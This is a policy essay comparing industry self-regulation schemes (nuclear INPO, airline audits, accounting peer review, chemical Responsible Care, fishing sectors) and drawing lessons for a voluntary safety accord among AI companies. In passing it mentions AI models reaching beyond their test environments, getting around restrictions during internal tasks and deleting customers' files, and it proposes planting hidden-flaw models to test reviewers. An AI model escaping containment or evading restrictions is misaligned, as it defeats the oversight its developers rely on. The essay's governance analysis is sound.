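By then, 37 months had passed since INPO's first warning. Private grades and meetings had failed to persuade the executives to act. INPO got results when it could reach the people who employed, insured and licensed them, and when a plant closure had made those people willing to listen.

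### The safety record and its other explanations

American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s. The country has had no comparable accident since. Utility executives and Nieh give INPO much of the credit.

Other explanations are plausible too. The NRC tightened its own rules after 1979. Devanney, who admires INPO's inspectors, thinks much of the improvement in the 1980s came from demand catching up with an industry that had built too many plants. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, so owners could earn more by keeping a reactor running. Many plants also passed to companies that specialised in operating them.

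These causes are hard to separate because every utility joined INPO, which left no non-members for comparison. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) describes the closest thing to an estimate, a 1998 model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In that model, INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The date helps a little, since most of the effects of market competition came later. But the result depends on assumptions about what the plants would have done without INPO, and the NRC was inspecting the same plants throughout.

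High output is also an imperfect measure of safety. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure. The hole had grown over several years while the plant kept generating electricity. INPO's evaluators visited in those years and didn't catch it. The NRC missed it too, even though it had inspectors based at the plant. It had also let the company postpone the inspection that eventually led to the discovery. The plant stayed shut for two years.

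INPO's method was more likely to catch Peach Bottom's problem than the hole in the reactor lid. Visiting reviewers can tell within days that supervisors aren't doing their jobs, but they won't find a hole under dried acid unless somebody cleans the lid and looks. Peer review judges how a company works, so it needs physical inspection alongside it.

The record abroad is weaker. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) to run similar reviews internationally. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a body in the United Nations system, had begun sending its own teams a few years earlier. Washington's *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime* describes these missions as friendly and collegial. They took place only at a government's invitation. The agency's rules of 1976 allowed it to initiate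 a mission itself, but two decades later it had never done so.

Washington lists several reasons why governments resisted anything stronger. Reactor designs differed, poorer countries needed the electricity more than they feared an accident, and countries with strict rules worried that a common standard would be set at the lowest level everyone could accept. The owner of Fukushima Daiichi belonged to WANO, but its membership didn't prevent the 2011 meltdowns. An agreement between American and Chinese AI developers would face most of the same problems.

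### Reactor start-ups that haven't joined

INPO developed with a fixed group of large utilities. Dozens of new companies, many founded by technology entrepreneurs, now want to build small reactors of unfamiliar designs. Camacho reported in April 2026 that Natura Resources was the only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for such reactors that had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join. An adviser to Aalo Atomics thought it was too early to commit because the NRC had not yet decided how to oversee very small reactors. Others said they might join or didn't answer.

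INPO was doing better outside the pilot programme, where 11 reactor suppliers had signed up, seven more companies had signed confidentiality agreements and another five were in early talks. But time is short, as five reactor designs achieved a sustained chain reaction between June and early November, according to POWER's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026).

A start-up's reluctance makes some financial sense. INPO's Jeff Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs a plant about $10 million. Devanney puts a plant's INPO dues at roughly the cost of its liability insurance, which averages $1.5 million a year per site. At those prices, INPO pays for itself if it prevents one shutdown every six or seven years, not counting the staff time spent on evaluations. A reactor with a fiftieth of the output loses far less when it stops, so the same dues would be much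 harder to justify.

Operators of small reactors also have less financial stake in accidents elsewhere, because Price-Anderson's retrospective premiums apply only to reactors of at least 100 megawatts. R Street (2019) cited a study for the American Nuclear Society which concluded that advanced small reactors should not have to pay for accidents at large plants. This exemption may be fair, but it removes one reason for a start-up to care how others run their reactors. A newcomer might also question the inspectors' motives. Devanney argues that the big utilities control INPO in practice and do not much want competitors.

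The utilities have more reason to worry about the start-ups. Voters who see an accident at a start-up's reactor on the news are unlikely to ask whether the company belonged to INPO, so the accident could put the original members out of business too. Their 47 years of inspecting each other would not prevent this, because they have no right to visit a company outside INPO.

Insurance may lead some of the start-ups to join INPO, because insurers use its standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Meanwhile, the NRC, the industry's regulator, voted in March 2026 for changes that cut its routine inspection hours at existing plants by 38%. Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026) quotes Nieh citing the industry's "high levels" of safety performance. Those plants all belong to INPO, so the NRC is partly relying on INPO's work. But some scholars, including Rees, have argued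 that self-regulation in the industry lasts only as long as companies fear stricter rules. If they are right, the cut weakens one of the pressures that made INPO's members behave well enough to justify it.

### How airlines pooled their audits

Airlines compete much harder than utilities did, but they also found a way to check each other. Many sell seats on one another's flights (code-sharing). A passenger who buys a ticket from Delta may travel on a plane that another airline owns, maintains and flies, so Delta has a stake in that airline's safety. In 1999, Delta suspended its code-sharing with Korean Air after a series of crashes, and from 2000 the American authorities expected US airlines to audit the safety of their foreign partners.

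At first, airlines audited each code-share partner separately, which was expensive and repetitive. If 20 airlines all code-share with one another and each audits the other 19, they carry out 380 audits, and every airline hosts 19 teams asking much the same questions. If each airline instead has one audit and shares the report with its partners, 20 audits are enough.

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, launched the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) in 2003. Accredited auditors check each airline against a common manual. An airline that passes goes on a public register and has to renew its registration regularly. Its partners can ask to see the full report. IATA later made registration a condition of membership.

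Under IOSA, competing airlines share the standard and the results, but specialist auditors do the inspections. Airlines therefore don't have to let a rival's pilots inspect them or rely on an audit by a competitor that might want them to fail. But they lose part of what makes peer review distinctive, because an auditor with a checklist may not notice what a working pilot from another airline would.

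IATA regularly reports lower accident rates for airlines on the register. This is only weak evidence that the audits reduce accidents, because well-run airlines are more likely to want to take part and to pass.

Code-sharing has a counterpart in AI. Amazon, for example, sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so a dangerous fault in one of those models would also be a problem for Amazon. A company that resells another's model can demand an audit as a condition of the contract, without waiting for an industry-wide agreement. If all six signatories of the White House accord wanted to audit each other, they would need 30 audits, or six if they shared the results.

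### What would carry over to AI companies

Other industries have tried to learn from INPO. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reported that Ellis and Pate explained its methods to the national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Five years later, Ellis gave a talk subtitled "Why Does It Work And Why Can't It Be Replicated?" The obstacles Ellis named all apply to AI companies.

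| | Nuclear utilities when they founded INPO | Airlines under IOSA | Signatories of the AI accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Little, since most served their own regions | Strong on many routes, with partnerships on others | Strong, with the same customers worldwide |
| Technology | Very similar reactors | The same few makes of aircraft | Similar kinds of model, with important details kept secret |
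| Standard | Detailed written objectives | A common audit manual | "Robust" controls, which each company defines for itself |
| Cost of leaving | Loss of essential insurance, once NEIL required membership | Loss of IATA membership and perhaps of partners | None in the accord |
| Disaster that changed minds | Three Mile Island | A series of crashes | None on that scale |

Competition is probably the biggest difference between nuclear operators and AI companies. An Illinois engineer who showed a Pennsylvania plant how to avoid shutdowns didn't lose the Illinois utility any customers, because the two utilities sold electricity to different people. A Google engineer who solves a safety problem for OpenAI may help it release its next model sooner, and might also return to Google knowing what that model can do.

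Secrecy may be a smaller problem than it looks, though. INPO criticized Peach Bottom's supervision, its training and its managers' refusal to listen, and the reviewers needed no trade secrets to do so. Visitors to an AI company could sit with the staff who monitor its models and watch how they respond to alerts. They could also ask the safety and product teams separately when the safety team last delayed a release. None of this requires access to a model's weights or training methods, although even discussing release dates would need some care.

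Reviewers could also check whether a company learns from other companies' accidents, which was INPO's original purpose. They could ask Google or xAI what it changed after other companies' models reached beyond their test environments. If it changed nothing, the AI industry is roughly where the nuclear industry was between the near miss at Davis-Besse and the accident at Three Mile Island.

AI companies would find it harder than nuclear operators to agree on grades. Nuclear operators can count unplanned shutdowns, which are common enough to compare and clearly related to safety. AI companies also have plenty of small failures, such as a model that gets around a restriction during an internal task. But each company decides what to record, and the one with the best monitoring may report the most incidents. Companies would need to agree on what counts as an incident before being ranked, or the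 scheme would penalize them for monitoring closely.

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, drew four lessons for AI from aviation and four from nuclear power. They concluded that voluntary schemes can play an important part in making frontier AI safer, because the companies have useful expertise and resources. They made five recommendations to industry groups, including the Frontier Model Forum, and two to national regulators. Their evidence, which comes from documents, expert assessments, accident statistics and case histories, shows that such schemes can help. It doesn't show how much of the improvement in either industry the schemes caused.

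*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* is less optimistic about what the companies will do voluntarily, and says the Forum is very far from being another INPO. It suggests that governments require AI companies to carry insurance, preferably from a mutual like NEIL. The utilities accepted such an arrangement only after Three Mile Island, and a government that wanted one for AI before a comparable accident would have to impose it.

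## Lenient reviewers: what happened when accounting firms reviewed each other

INPO's reviewers gave the Peach Bottom plant their lowest possible grade. The largest American accounting firms reviewed one another for about 25 years, but none of them ever got a failing report. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a favourable review a few months before Andersen collapsed.

### Why a reviewer might keep quiet

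Suppose OpenAI's engineers review Google and find that it skipped an important safety test. If they report this, Google will run the test, which cuts OpenAI's expected losses from an accident by $20 million. But Google's engineers will review OpenAI next year, and they may look harder for faults if they are annoyed. Say that costs OpenAI $10 million. The report may also become public and convince legislators that no AI company runs its tests properly, which costs OpenAI another $15 million. Reporting would then cost OpenAI $25 million and save it $20 million, so it does better to say nothing.

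Raising the cost of both accidents and scandals doesn't help much. If both costs doubled, reporting the fault would save OpenAI $40 million and cost it $40 million. Keeping the report confidential, as INPO does, helps more, because OpenAI then gains $20 million and risks only $10 million.

Group size also matters, because a reviewer in a group of five or six firms will certainly meet the same firm again, while one in a group of a thousand may never do so. Repeated dealings usually help people cooperate, since each can punish the other for cheating, but they can equally sustain a habit of overlooking each other's faults, even if nobody openly proposes it.

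### How the reviews worked

Peer review in accounting began as an alternative to government inspection. Auditors had failed to warn investors before the collapse of the Penn Central railroad and the fraud at Equity Funding, and by 1976 Congress was considering tighter regulation. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's association, responded in 1977 by creating a system of peer review and a Public Oversight Board of prominent outsiders to monitor it. John Burton, a Columbia professor and former chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), predicted that people would see the reviews as "mutual back scratching".

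Participation was voluntary at first. AICPA members rejected compulsory reviews in one vote and accepted them in a second, in January 1988, after the SEC had threatened to start its own inspections (Löhlein, 2016, *From peer review to PCAOB inspections*).

Every three years, reviewers interviewed a firm's staff, read the paperwork from a sample of its audits and judged whether its quality controls worked. They then published one of four opinions. A clean opinion meant they had found no significant weaknesses. An "unmodified" opinion could list weaknesses that were significant but not serious. Serious weaknesses led to a "modified" opinion and very serious ones to an "adverse" opinion.

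A firm could choose its own reviewer, and more than 90% chose another accounting firm over a mixed team. The AICPA did not let two firms review each other, but its rule still allowed firm A to review B, B to review C and C to review A. Reviewers normally skipped audits that were the subject of a lawsuit, so they missed many of the audits most likely to have gone wrong.

In 25 years of peer review, no major firm received an adverse or qualified report, according to *Independent Oversight of the Auditing Profession*. This 2007 speech gave the personal view of a member of the PCAOB, the board that later replaced peer review. The speaker thought reviewers had been too ready to believe that the errors they found were isolated. Reviewers could be stricter with firms outside the "Big Five" (Andersen, Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers). In the 2001–2002 round, for example,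 Ernst & Young gave a modified report to McGladrey & Pullen, a smaller national firm.

An SEC staff report concluded that reviews of the Big Five often contained major mistakes and that the final assessments often ignored them, according to CNN/Money's *SEC cut accounting report* (2002), which cited the Wall Street Journal. The SEC never finished the report. A spokeswoman said it "just petered out" after Harvey Pitt, who had worked as a lawyer for all five firms, became chairman in August 2001.

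The firms also resisted scrutiny by the Public Oversight Board. In January 2000, the SEC announced that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers had found more than 8,000 breaches of the rules meant to keep auditors independent of their clients. The board began special reviews to find out whether other firms had the same problem. According to its *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002), the AICPA section that funded the board refused that May to pay for the reviews. The Big Five then agreed to narrower reviews, but by January 2002 the board still hadn't received documents it had requested the previous July. Meanwhile, PricewaterhouseCoopers passed its peer review in 2000 with an unmodified opinion.

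### Deloitte's review of Andersen

Deloitte reviewed Andersen in 1998 and reported no problems. In November 2001, Deloitte was less than a week from presenting the results of its next review when Enron, one of Andersen's largest clients, announced it would correct four years of accounts.

Deloitte extended its review to cover a sample of other audits by the Houston office that had audited Enron, as well as Andersen's guidance and training on the kinds of transaction that Enron had misreported. But it didn't review the Enron audits themselves, because investors had already sued Andersen over them.

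Deloitte looked at 240 Andersen audits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review*. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) reported that Deloitte criticised some of Andersen's documentation, its communication with clients' audit committees and its handling of the letters in which managers vouch for their accounts. Deloitte still gave Andersen an unmodified overall opinion, and Andersen publicised the review as "the most extensive peer review in the firm's history".

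Shortly afterwards, Andersen admitted that its staff had shredded documents about Enron. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

Deloitte's opinion is weaker evidence of lenient reciprocity than it seems. The Public Oversight Board's staff spent about 700 hours supervising the review, visited most of the offices that Deloitte visited, and agreed with its opinion. The board's chairman had once been a partner at Andersen, but had left 20 years earlier. The rules explain much of the failure, because Deloitte had to judge Andersen's quality controls without seeing the audit that everyone was worried about. An honest reviewer could therefore have reached the same opinion, although a lenient one would have welcomed the restriction.

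### The move to a public inspector

The Public Oversight Board voted to dissolve itself in January 2002, after the SEC and the big firms had designed a replacement without consulting it. In its final report, the board credited peer review with improving auditing, especially in the early years, but acknowledged that people now saw the process as "clubby". The board proposed that salaried inspectors examine the largest firms every year.

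Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The PCAOB chooses its own inspectors, who can't be current employees of accounting firms. Public companies pay for it through a compulsory fee, so the accounting firms can't cut off its funding. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones every three years. Accounting firms still review each other's audits of private companies.

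### Evidence that the reviews were informative

Clients would have had no reason to pay attention to the reviews if the reviews had been worthless. *The credibility of self-regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) tested whether clients did pay attention by counting how many public clients each accounting firm gained and lost in the year after its review. The study covered 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003.

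| Opinion | Firms | Average change in clients | Firms that gained clients overall | Firms that lost clients overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 453 | +3.5% | 13% | 6% |
| Unmodified, with weaknesses | 507 | −0.3% | 14% | 14% |
| Modified or adverse | 41 | −6.8% | 5% | 29% |

Clients seem to have learned from the reviews which firms were bad. Hilary and Lennox found no sign that clients were already leaving those firms in the year before the reviews, and clients reacted only to weaknesses that they couldn't have seen for themselves. Firms with clean opinions were also less likely to have clients whose misleading accounts had led to SEC action.

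These results provide very little evidence about the largest firms. Only seven of the 1,001 firms were national firms, and the sample left out Andersen because its review had ended as the Enron scandal was unfolding. The median firm had 25 staff and one public client. When Hilary and Lennox removed the national firms, the results hardly changed, so the study mainly shows that small accounting firms gave each other useful reviews.

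The study also found that competitors were tougher reviewers. A reviewer counted as a competitor if both firms were national or within 50 miles of each other. By the study's estimates, a firm with a 45% chance of a clean opinion from a distant reviewer would have about a 31% chance from a competitor. Hilary and Lennox read every reviewed firm's reply and found none that disputed its review, which suggests that competitors weren't simply being unfair. The finding is encouraging for AI companies, which all compete with each other. However, the Big Five also competed, and none of their reviews of each other produced a failing report.

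Accounting firms that reviewed others got better opinions in their own reviews. Reviewers may have gone easy on each other, or better firms may have been more likely to become reviewers.

In *Auditing the auditors*, Lennox and Pittman (2010) extended the data to 1,982 peer reviews and compared them with 545 PCAOB reports. They found that firms were more likely to change reviewers after a modified or adverse opinion, which gave reviewers a commercial reason to be lenient. Yet the peer reviews had identified many of the weaker firms. The PCAOB tended to inspect firms with poor peer reviews first, and it found more weaknesses there.

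Clients didn't react to the PCAOB's own reports. Lennox and Pittman attribute this to what the reports leave out. The reports give no overall grade, and the PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. The PCAOB's inspectors were more independent than the peer reviewers had been, but clients learned less from them. Again, there is little evidence about the biggest firms, since only ten of the 545 reports covered the Big Four that remained after Andersen's collapse.

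Löhlein reviewed 47 studies of the two systems and concluded that both were associated with better audits, but the research had not settled many of the arguments between their supporters. One of those studies, a survey by Russell and Armitage, found that almost half of the firms had worked on the selected files before handing them to the reviewer, and a fifth had chosen which audits the reviewer would see. Both practices limit what even a strict reviewer can find.

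### Testing reviewers with planted faults

A reviewer who always writes "no serious problems" will usually be right if serious problems are rare. This makes it hard to tell an honest reviewer from a lazy or lenient one. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes that an employer occasionally and secretly ask a worker to misbehave, then pay the monitor according to whether the monitor reports it. The monitor then has to look for misbehavior and report truthfully on what they find. Rahman calls the result "virtual enforcement" because workers behave well almost all of the time, rather than always. Airports do something similar when undercover testers carry fake weapons through security.

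For AI companies, a neutral organiser could plant faults in the material that reviewers see, without anyone having to switch off a real safeguard. The organiser might remove a biosecurity test from a copy of the company's records, or add a security alert that nobody had followed up. It could also give reviewers a model with a hidden flaw, provided the model stayed on an isolated system.

Suppose reviewers find a real, serious fault in 5% of reviews and a planted one in another 10%, and can't tell them apart. When they find a fault, there is a two-in-three chance that it is planted. If hiding a real fault earns their company goodwill worth $20 million, and hiding a planted one leads to a fine, their company does better on average by reporting faults as long as the fine is more than $10 million. If the organiser plants faults in only 1% of reviews, the chance that a fault is planted falls to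 one in six and the fine has to exceed $100 million, so a few token tests a decade wouldn't be enough.

The details matter a great deal:

- The company under review should know as little as possible about the planted faults, because it could warn the reviewers. In Rahman's scheme, the worker who misbehaves on request knows about the test, so the worker and the monitor could cheat together.
- A company caught with a real fault may claim that it was planted. To prevent this, the organiser could log a fingerprint of each planted fault before the review, using the method described earlier for training schedules.
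- The organiser has to decide in advance what overall grade a planted fault deserves. Deloitte did report weaknesses at Andersen, but they didn't affect its opinion. A test that only asked whether reviewers had mentioned a fault would have missed this kind of leniency.
- Someone has to check the other faults that reviewers report. Otherwise, they could pass every test by reporting everything as a fault.

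Planted faults also can't show whether reviewers would notice a danger that the organiser hasn't thought of.

Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, is more pessimistic about monitors who monitor each other. In that model, each monitor can make a corrupt deal with the next one to avoid a punishment that would hurt them both. If rewards and punishments are limited, monitoring becomes impossible. The model assumes that monitors have no ethical motives, which is too harsh for AI companies, where many safety researchers care about the risks. But the possibility of corrupt deals is a good reason to give control of the planted faults and the fines to someone the companies have nothing to offer.

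### Which safeguards would work for six companies

**Random assignment** would stop companies from choosing a lenient reviewer or replacing a strict one. In accounting, where the scheme had more than 1,200 firms, it would also have made two firms unlikely to meet again soon. That advantage mostly disappears with six companies. If each company reviews one other and the draw is random, there is a 40% chance that at least two will review each other. The organiser can redraw to avoid this, but each company would still have a one-in-five chance of being reviewed next year by the company it reviewed this year, and a 67% chance of this happening within five years.

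Business ties further shrink the pool of possible reviewers. Google has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so neither should review the other. Nvidia supplies chips to the other five signatories and has invested in several of them, so it might not want to upset any of them. That leaves only Meta, OpenAI and xAI to review Anthropic. Random assignment is still worth having because it's easy to do, but the companies will know each other anyway.

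Review teams drawn from several companies, which INPO already uses, should do more to prevent leniency. If three reviewers from different companies each have an 80% chance of hiding a fault, and they decide independently, the chance that all three hide it is only 51%. For this to help, each reviewer must be able to file a separate report. Hilary and Lennox found that teams appointed by the AICPA were harsher than other reviewers, although the sample included only 14 of their reviews. The members' employers may all fear the same scandal, so at least one or two members should come from outside the industry. The team should also exclude people from a company's investors or main suppliers.

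Published findings give customers and legislators something to act on. Accounting firms' clients responded to the overall grade and to weaknesses in a firm's controls, so reports on AI companies should probably include both. They should also list what the reviewers did not examine. An unmodified report would have been much less reassuring if it had said that the reviewers did not look at Enron. But publication reintroduces the $15 million cost of scandal from the first example, so on its own it could make reviewers more lenient.

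Re-inspecting a sample of reviews would make leniency riskier. Suppose a second team, from outside the group, repeats two of the six reviews each year and catches 70% of hidden faults. A reviewer who hides a fault then has a 23% chance of being found out, so a fine would have to exceed about $86 million to outweigh $20 million of goodwill. If the second team repeats all six reviews, a fine of $29 million is enough. A small group has an advantage here, because repeating every review wouldn't be feasible if there were hundreds a year.

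The second team must be free to examine whatever the first team couldn't, including matters in litigation. The Public Oversight Board's staff closely supervised Deloitte's review of Andersen, but they followed the same rules as Deloitte, so they didn't examine Andersen's work for Enron either.

Repeating every review also protects honest reviewers. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies what happens when the target of a complaint can retaliate against the person who made it. If inspectors act only after a complaint, the target can infer from their arrival that somebody has complained. With only three or four possible reviewers, an AI company could easily guess who it was. If a second team comes every year regardless, the company can't infer from its arrival that anyone complained.

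## Consequences: what a group can do to a member that breaks the standard

Suppose reviewers find that a company released a model before finishing the safety tests it had promised. The White House accord states no consequences for this (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026), so the other signatories would have to agree on some. Those consequences will deter the company only if it expects to lose more from them than it gains by releasing early.

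### How large a penalty has to be

A company that thinks only about money will keep to the standard if:

(chance that the group detects a breach) × (penalty) > gain from the breach

If releasing a model early earns a company $500 million, the penalty needed to deter this must exceed $10 billion when the chance of detection is 5%, $2 billion when it is 25%, and $1 billion when it is 50%. Better monitoring therefore lets a group use milder penalties, which its members are more likely to accept.

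The penalty can include lost profit as well as fines. If the group can make the company withdraw the model and give up $400 million of the profit, that $400 million counts towards the $2 billion.

The group also has to impose the penalties it threatens. If members penalise only half the breaches they detect, the penalty has to exceed $4 billion. In a laboratory experiment, Sousa (2010) found that penalties did not promote cooperation when they were unlikely to be enforced.

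Wrongful penalties weaken deterrence as well. Suppose the group would penalise a compliant company 10% of the time. Breaking the standard then raises the risk of a penalty from 10% to 25%, so the penalty has to exceed $3.3 billion to outweigh the $500 million gain. With a penalty that large, a compliant company would lose $333 million on average, which gives it a good reason not to join.

Some companies would keep to a standard even without penalties, because their staff believe in it or because their executives don't want to be embarrassed in front of other executives. The American chemical industry relied on motives like these for more than a decade.

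### Responsible Care, a standard without penalties

The chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989, when public opinion of the industry was falling after the Bhopal disaster. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work on reducing waste but didn't specify by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it hadn't expelled anyone by the time of the first large study.

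That study, King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. King and Lenox took the toxic emissions that each plant reported to the government, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of its size and type. About 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members owned roughly a third of the plants.

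Large, well-known companies and those that concentrated on chemicals were more likely to be members, which makes sense because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. But companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were also more likely to be members. With no outside checks and little risk of expulsion, a dirty company could share the programme's good name at little cost.

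Members then improved more slowly than non-members, relative to similar plants. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, so the study is better evidence that the programme failed to speed members up than that it slowed them down. Members contributed to a fall of nearly half in the industry's total toxic emissions over the period, but they improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members sped up. King and Lenox suggest that campaigners may have turned their attention to companies outside the programme.

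Companies that found pollution hard to reduce may have been the most eager to join, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this by using reasons for joining that were unrelated to the plant being measured. For example, if local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the programme becomes easier for Dow, but the pressure doesn't directly change what its plant in Louisiana emits. Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so the increase equals about four years of lost progress.

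The size of that effect is uncertain. The method assumes that what Dow learns from cleaning up one plant doesn't help it clean up another. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found increases in only some of its estimates, and those increases were smaller. But neither study found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

By contrast, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership cut accidents by 69%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. Using a second method, they estimated a reduction of only 0.66 a year for every 100 plants, which would still have saved $180 million a year.

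One plausible reason the same programme would prevent accidents but not pollution is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, so managers will follow good safety advice even if nobody checks. A company that spends money on cutting legal emissions gets much less in return. If that is right, AI companies could help each other stop models from deleting customers' files even with no penalties in place, since each company wants to prevent that anyway. They would need penalties for duties that cost more than they earn, such as delaying a profitable release.

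The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. These results don't rule out a small benefit, but they give little support to the idea that auditors alone will fix a weak standard.

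The certificate showed that a company had a system for managing its environmental and safety work, not that it had met a limit on emissions. An auditor could therefore approve a heavy polluter with well-organised paperwork. The programme still relies on audits. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) counts nearly 1,200 member facilities that undergo them and reports a 6% fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017. Without a comparison with other companies, the fall is weak evidence about the effect of the audits.

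### The fishing sector that protected its president

In New England's fishing industry, penalties fall on the whole group. Boat owners who catch cod, flounder and similar fish can join groups called sectors. The regulator, the National Marine Fisheries Service, gives each sector an annual quota for each stock. If a sector exceeds a quota, the regulator deducts the excess from the next year's quota, so one owner's overfishing can cost the others money. In return for its quota, a sector must monitor its own catch and discipline its members.

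Sector IX's rules allowed it to issue warnings, impose fines, order boats to stop fishing, demand a security deposit or expel a member. But its president, Carlos Rafael, was also its dominant boat owner, and his daughter was the manager who was supposed to investigate breaches.

Rafael also owned the company that bought the fish from his boats. The regulator received reports from both the boat and the buyer, which should have made it hard to lie, but Rafael controlled both and could make the false figures match. From 2012 to 2015, he misreported the species and weight of fish caught by 13 boats. Undercover tax agents posing as people who wanted to buy his business uncovered the fraud, which his fellow members had not reported.

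The shared quota gave the other members a reason to care about overfishing, but the regulator could deduct only the excess it knew about, so they lost nothing while the false reports went undetected. Anyone who suspected Rafael would also have had to complain to his daughter.

Rafael pleaded guilty in March 2017. Two months later, the sector told the regulator that it had removed him as president and stopped its boats from using his company as their main buyer. By late October, the new board's enforcement committee had been meeting for months but had given no sign of penalising anyone, and the sector still hadn't worked out how much fish its members had really caught. The region's fishery council had voted in September to ask the regulator to enforce the rules. Its executive director, Tom Nies, said Sector IX had failed to comply with its own enforcement provisions (New England Fisheries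 Management Council, 2017).

On 20 November, the regulator closed the whole sector. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Disapproval of Northeast Fishery Sector IX Operational Plan* (2017) ordered any boat fishing on the sector's quota to return to port immediately. The sector held 60 permits, and its members couldn't move their boats to another sector until the next fishing year. The regulator gave no advance notice because members might have rushed to catch or lease out the rest of the quota.

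A court sentenced Rafael to 46 months in prison, fined him $200,000 and took his interest in four boats. In 2018, the regulator calculated how much quota Sector IX owed and let it lease out the rest, but not fish, according to the National Marine Fisheries Service's *2018 Sector Operations Plans and Allocation of Northeast Multispecies Annual Catch Entitlements*. By then, the boats involved in the fraud were enrolled in Sector VII, according to the same rule. A company could likewise avoid the consequences of a breach by moving its models to another group, unless its penalties still applied there.

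Regulators would find it much harder to close a whole group of AI companies than a fishing sector. When Sector IX stopped fishing, people could still buy fish from other boats. But if the government suspended the models of all six signatories because xAI had falsified a test, hospitals and banks would lose services they use every day. The companies know this, so few would believe a threat to suspend them all.

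### Small farmers who share a certificate

Organic farming has a better-designed joint penalty. A farmer with two hectares of coffee often can't afford an inspection by an outside certifier, so many small farmers share a certificate. European Union rules allow a group to have up to 2,000 members. The group's own inspectors visit every farm each year, and the outside certifier visits a sample of farms to check the inspectors' work.

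If one farmer uses a banned pesticide, the group can suspend that farmer without automatically losing its certificate. The certifier must withdraw the certificate from everyone if the group's internal checks are so poor that buyers can no longer trust its products to be organic, for instance because the group fails to detect or deal with breaches. Members who lose certification have to sell their coffee at the ordinary price.

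This difference affects whether companies report honestly. If every breach at one AI company cost each of the others $100 million, OpenAI's reviewers would lose their employer $100 million by reporting a skipped test at Google. If the companies paid only when they had failed to report or correct a breach, OpenAI would be safer reporting the skipped test. Sector IX might also have stayed open if it had investigated Rafael's fraud and punished those involved.

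An AI scheme would need someone to do the outside certifier's job. Otherwise, the companies could agree to report nothing, and nobody would know that their checks had failed.

### Guards and small fines

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems, some for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified features that the long-lasting arrangements shared. Two of them concern enforcement: monitors either used the resource themselves or answered to those who did, and penalties were usually mild for a first or minor offence and rose with repetition and seriousness.

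In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The official who enforced it kept half of the fines. Some Japanese villages hired guards to patrol the common land, and custom allowed the guards to demand cash and sake from people they caught. In the Turkish fishery at Alanya, boats took turns at the best fishing spots. A fisher whose turn it was would quickly notice an intruder, so monitoring took almost no extra effort.

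A small fine can be enough in a village because the gain from one extra cow is small and the neighbours will probably notice the cow. The fine also shows the offender that somebody is watching, and reassures others that they aren't the only ones obeying the rule. Ostrom argued that a heavy fine could backfire if it fell on someone who usually obeyed the rules but broke one in an emergency.

AI companies could use a similar scale for minor breaches. A company that reported an incident late might receive a private warning the first time, a public notice the second and a fine the third. But a small first penalty makes no sense for releasing a model that can help build a biological weapon, because there may be no chance to punish a second offence. The standard should list such breaches separately and set the full penalty for a first offence.

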